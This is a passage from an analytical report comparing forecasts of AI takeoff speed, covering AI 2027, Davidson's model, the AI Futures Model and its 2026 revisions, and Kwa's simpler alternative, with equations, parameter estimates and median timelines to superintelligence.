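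Kokotajlo and Lifland reply mainly that better research taste gets more progress out of the same compute. They point out that the roughly sixfold gain from better researchers in their survey assumed no extra compute. AI companies also pay their top researchers very large salaries, which would make little sense if only chips mattered. And AI performance for a given amount of compute keeps improving, although some of this progress comes from training small models to imitate large ones.

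These replies are good evidence that researchers' quality matters, but they don't show how much it can make up for a shortage of compute, because the best researchers have always worked at companies whose compute was growing. High salaries are consistent with good taste making research three times as fast, but AI 2027 requires a much larger speedup.

A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. Extrapolating, they estimated that an AI twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the median would use compute 100 times as well as that employee does. They called this quite aggressive but reasonable, since they saw no sign of a slowdown among the best people. AI 2027 uses a more conservative assumption of about a tenfold advantage at that milestone.

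Another commenter suggested that AI could avoid slow experiments by training very small models quickly and applying the lessons to large ones. The critic doubted that this would be enough, because algorithms found this way might improve some abilities but not other important ones, and because building a leading model involves much more than finding algorithms.

Small experiments can also mislead. In Droppo and Elibol's comparison, transformers have no advantage over the older LSTM design in small enough training runs, so a researcher limited to that scale would have seen no reason to switch.

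But the leading company in the scenario could also run large experiments. Dean gives it more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP for experiments in 2027, enough to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 about 1,000 times. That would be a huge budget for human researchers, but 50,000 AI agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them, would get only one run of that size for every 1,500 years of work at a top human researcher's pace (own calculations). The agents would have plenty of time to think about each large experiment, and the two sides disagree about whether so much thought is worth anything.

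Anthropic's 2026 comparison of research choices doesn't settle this, because it didn't measure how much compute AI's better choices saved.

### The time it takes to retrain

Better algorithms don't help until developers have used them in a working system. In Davidson's simulation, they improve the largest training run in the next time step, although a real run can last for months.

AI 2027 mostly avoids the problem by assuming that the company keeps training the system it already has. In Dean's projection, the company uses 2 × 10^28 FLOP to train a large model between April 2026 and March 2027. The next two systems build on that model, each with about half as much additional training. By late 2027, only 5% of training compute goes to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

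If the company had to start again from scratch, repeating the original training run at its late-2027 pace would take about eight months, almost as long as the scenario's whole takeoff. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same run would take less than four weeks (own calculations). A new design that the company couldn't add to its existing model would therefore cause the longest delay if it came early in takeoff, before many improvements had accumulated.

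Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a report arguing that retraining is unlikely to determine whether a software explosion happens. But one full retraining run near the start could add more than half a year to AI 2027's one-year forecast, while the same delay would be a much smaller share of a takeoff lasting three to five years.

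## The AI Futures Model, which combines the two approaches

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Model, a simulation that combines Davidson's effective compute with AI 2027's research taste. With Lifland's inputs, the median run takes about five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect this to happen faster, with medians of about two years and one and a half years respectively, because the model leaves out some ways in which AI could speed up progress. The model predicts a slower takeoff than AI 2027 did, mainly because AI's research taste improves less with each advance in software.

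The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, describes three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and an intelligence explosion. The model takes effective compute, gradual task automation and diminishing returns to research from earlier models such as Davidson's, and keeps AI 2027's milestones and emphasis on research taste. It leaves out Davidson's feedback through economic growth and chip design.

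### Automating coding

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This is a weaker milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder. An Automated Coder using 5% of the company's compute only has to be as productive as the human coders would be without AI, while a superhuman coder has to match 30 copies of each of them, all working 30 times as fast.

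Davidson estimated the effective compute needed for AGI from comparisons with the human brain. The new model originally used METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecasters guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimated how much effective compute reaching it would take.

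In the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up coding before it can do every coding task. The share of tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model combines human and AI work with the same kind of formula as Davidson's, but sets ρ, which controls how strongly tasks bottleneck each other, to −2 instead of −0.5. When AI has automated half of coding, unlimited AI labour can therefore multiply total coding labour by at most 2.8, compared with 8 under Davidson's value (own calculation).

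Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run:

experiments = [α × (compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (labour^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of compute, and ρ is about −0.16. The powers 0.65 and 0.5 reflect diminishing returns to adding more compute or more coders at once. Lifland put the limit on the speedup from coding labour alone at about 15-fold, and the forecasters' 90% interval for it runs from 2 to about 200. Doubling the compute for experiments multiplies this limit by about 1.6 (own calculation), whereas in Davidson's model it doubles it.

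### Automating research taste

The second stage ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher and AI can do all AI research. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiments

Lifland initially estimated that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. In the model, AI replaces the people it outperforms, and the company's overall research taste is the average of everyone who remains. Taste therefore rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI makes all the choices.

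How quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute is harder to estimate, because there was almost no public research on it. The forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar pace.

### The intelligence explosion

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Software improves according to this equation:

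growth in software per year = research effort × software^(1 − β)

A tenfold improvement in software requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 10^β. The same improvement makes AI's taste 10^m times as good. If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than research gets harder. Progress then accelerates even without more compute or better coding, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

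In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each tenfold improvement in software requires 2.07 times as much cumulative research but makes taste only 1.77 times as good, so the next one takes about 17% longer (own calculation). Each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last.

These numbers give an r of 0.79 (m ÷ β), if r counts doublings in the value of AI's research. The value is low because better software improves taste only modestly, not because software is hard to improve. Each doubling of cumulative research brings 3.2 doublings of software, compared with 1.25 in Davidson's 2023 report, although research effort in this model also includes taste and compute (own calculations).

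That also makes the distance longer. A superintelligent AI researcher needs about 14 times the taste of the best human. At Lifland's m, reaching that level from the best human's takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, while AI 2027's figures imply about 1.4 OOMs (own calculations). The units differ somewhat, because the new model defines effective compute as the amount present-day methods would need to match later AI.

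### Growth in compute

Compute keeps growing during takeoff in the AI Futures Model, unlike in AI 2027's forecast, but the forecasters choose the growth rates in advance. A company divides its compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders.

After 2030, the leading company's compute roughly doubles each year at first, but growth slows to about 1.25-fold a year by the late 2050s. A takeoff that begins in 2030 therefore gains about 0.3 OOMs of physical compute in its first year, compared with about 0.2 for one that begins in 2045 (own calculation). Lifland said on AXRP that companies can't keep increasing their investment, chips and research staff at recent rates, so if AI hasn't automated research by the early 2030s, automation could take much longer.

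In the model, takeoff is usually slow if the Automated Coder arrives late. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to reach each milestone would probably use it inefficiently. That would leave so much room for improvement that takeoff could be extremely fast.

### How long takeoff lasts

The table shows the results with Lifland's inputs and the forecast he made after considering what the model omits.

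| Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than three years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | 2 years |

Lifland's adjustments mostly speed up the slower runs. AI could automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy. This would take longer than improving software, but it could still bring superintelligence within three years if the software feedback loop is weak. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

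Kokotajlo makes similar adjustments. His median is about one and a half years, so he thinks a takeoff within one year is less likely than not. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more for now than evidence about any single input.

In an AXRP interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland gave a median of 1.25 years from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. His 80th percentile for reaching superintelligence was roughly ten years after the Automated Coder. These figures predate that year's revisions.

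The speed at which AI's taste improves does most to separate fast runs from slow ones. Several other inputs can stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years, including:

- how much better the best researchers are than the median one
- how fast software was improving in 2024
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the compute
- how good the Automated Coder's taste is
- how far AI has to advance beyond the best AI researchers to match experts in other fields

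### Why the new model is slower than the old one

The AI Futures Project post compares the two models from the superhuman coder onward. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. It also assigns less probability to very slow takeoffs, probably because growth in compute can lead to superintelligence even if the software feedback loop does not sustain itself.

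The forecasters attribute the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to their new way of estimating whether progress accelerates. In April 2025, they estimated r from a rough guess about how long people would need to reach a milestone. The new model instead combines the gap between the best and median researchers, the speed at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which research improves software. AI 2027 had already estimated the researcher gap, and the new software estimate is fairly aggressive, so they conclude that slower improvement in taste explains most of the difference.

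In AI 2027, each doubling of the AI research progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of runs, and makes it accelerate at least as strongly as in AI 2027 in only 17%.

The post gives AI 2027's r as 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, although the 2025 forecast put it at about 4. The lower values appear to be based on doublings of the multiplier instead of the value of AI's labour. From a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, the multiplier rises tenfold while cumulative research grows about 2.3-fold, which gives an r of 2.8. On the last step, the multiplier rises eightfold and cumulative research grows 3.8-fold, which gives 1.56 (own calculations).

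Part of the change comes from dropping AI 2027's assumption that a superhuman coder arrives early. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all runs. If AI is easy to improve before the superhuman coder, it is probably easy to improve afterwards too.

The new model also predicts a later superhuman coder, in December 2031 rather than January 2027 with median inputs. About two of these five years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before then. The old timelines forecast had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland illustrated the mistake with a hypothetical AI that could speed up present-day research a million times. If software were already near its limits, this AI would make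 little further progress, because there would be hardly anything left to find. The 2025 takeoff forecast avoided the mistake because its estimates of how long the research would take humans alone already allowed for diminishing returns.

The other three years come in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and including compute for experiments.

### The 2026 revisions

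In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, with a similar shift for Lifland. These revisions moved up when takeoff might start without changing how long it might last.

The AI Futures Project's August update moved the dates slightly earlier again and added two ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and suggests a date around May 2028 (own calculation). Forecasts based on time horizons and revenue gave similar dates.

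Two changes in the August update affect takeoff speed. The model now simulates the training run needed to put better algorithms to use, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimates for research taste, which would speed takeoff up, after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.

The table shows how the forecasters' August estimates affect acceleration from taste alone. The last two columns are this report's own calculations. They use Lifland's December value of β throughout and assume that his December result was based on the estimates he revised in August.

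| Forecaster | Speed of taste improvement (model's units) | Best researcher compared with median | r | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 1.19 | 0.89 |

On these figures, progress from taste alone slows down in Lifland's median case and speeds up in Kokotajlo's. Both cases are much closer to the threshold of 1 than AI 2027 was, so fairly small errors in the estimates could reverse either result.

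Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, mentions P-Zero's preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that also holds for open-ended research, AI might have expert taste by the time it can replace coders, and the second stage would be short. But a choice of research direction is much harder to check than an answer to one of the evaluation's tasks.

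Halstead also caps takeoff in each run of the model at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI that automates chip production. To allow for unknown delays, he includes a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. His takeoff ends when AI matches top experts, before superintelligence.

All the August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, instead shows the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

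### Criticism of the model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and depends too heavily on one of them, which sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon become easier. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters acknowledged this weakness in August and now give coding uplift the most weight. This addresses the problem for the arrival date, but the takeoff forecast still depends on uncertain estimates of research taste.

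Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. In it, AI never fully automates AI research, and Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1/(1 − f), where f is the share automated. In January 2026, f was between 25% and 50%, and in the median run it reaches 99% in 2032. This rise takes more than six years, while Davidson's median time from 20% to full automation of research is 4.3 years. With Kwa's inputs, going from 20% to 99% takes about 4 to 11 OOMs of effective compute (own calculation), so Davidson's best guess of four is at the bottom of the range.

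Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and most of his runs still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Very powerful AI could therefore arrive without a taste-driven explosion. But he doesn't present this as a takeoff forecast, because superhuman taste could make progress much faster than his model allows.

Kwa also disagrees with Lifland about how labour and compute combine. His formula lets progress rise without limit if compute becomes infinite while labour stays the same, which Lifland considers implausible. Kwa replies that infinite compute might let developers build superintelligence in days or weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years. The choice of formula has little effect on his results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models.

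Another objection is that the model assumes each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor, even far beyond the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would then choose experiments about 50 times as well, and nobody knows whether choices that good exist. The forecasters cite a survey of 12 people that roughly supports the assumption among human researchers. They also build in limits that slow the improvement at higher levels, but the survey can't show where those limits are.

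### Comparing the forecasts over the same stretch

The last row of the table extends Davidson's forecast by placing the superhuman coder on his scale and allowing up to a year between full automation and superintelligence.

| Forecast | Starting point | Median years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | 1.5 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated Coder | 2 |
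| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs | Automated Coder | About 5 |
| Davidson, 2023 (own calculation) | Superhuman coder | Up to 1.3 to 3.3 |

The Automated Coder is easier to build than the superhuman coder, so the three forecasts that start from it cover some extra progress. Starting from the superhuman coder would shorten them and bring Kokotajlo's forecast close to AI 2027's. Lifland's forecast is between AI 2027's and the middle of Davidson's range. The unadjusted model's forecast is nearer to the 2023 report's than to AI 2027's, and may be slower than both.

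The forecasts differ less about the end of takeoff. Lifland's medians put superintelligence about nine months after AI that matches top experts, a milestone similar to Davidson's AGI (own calculation, approximate because it subtracts medians). Davidson guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year.
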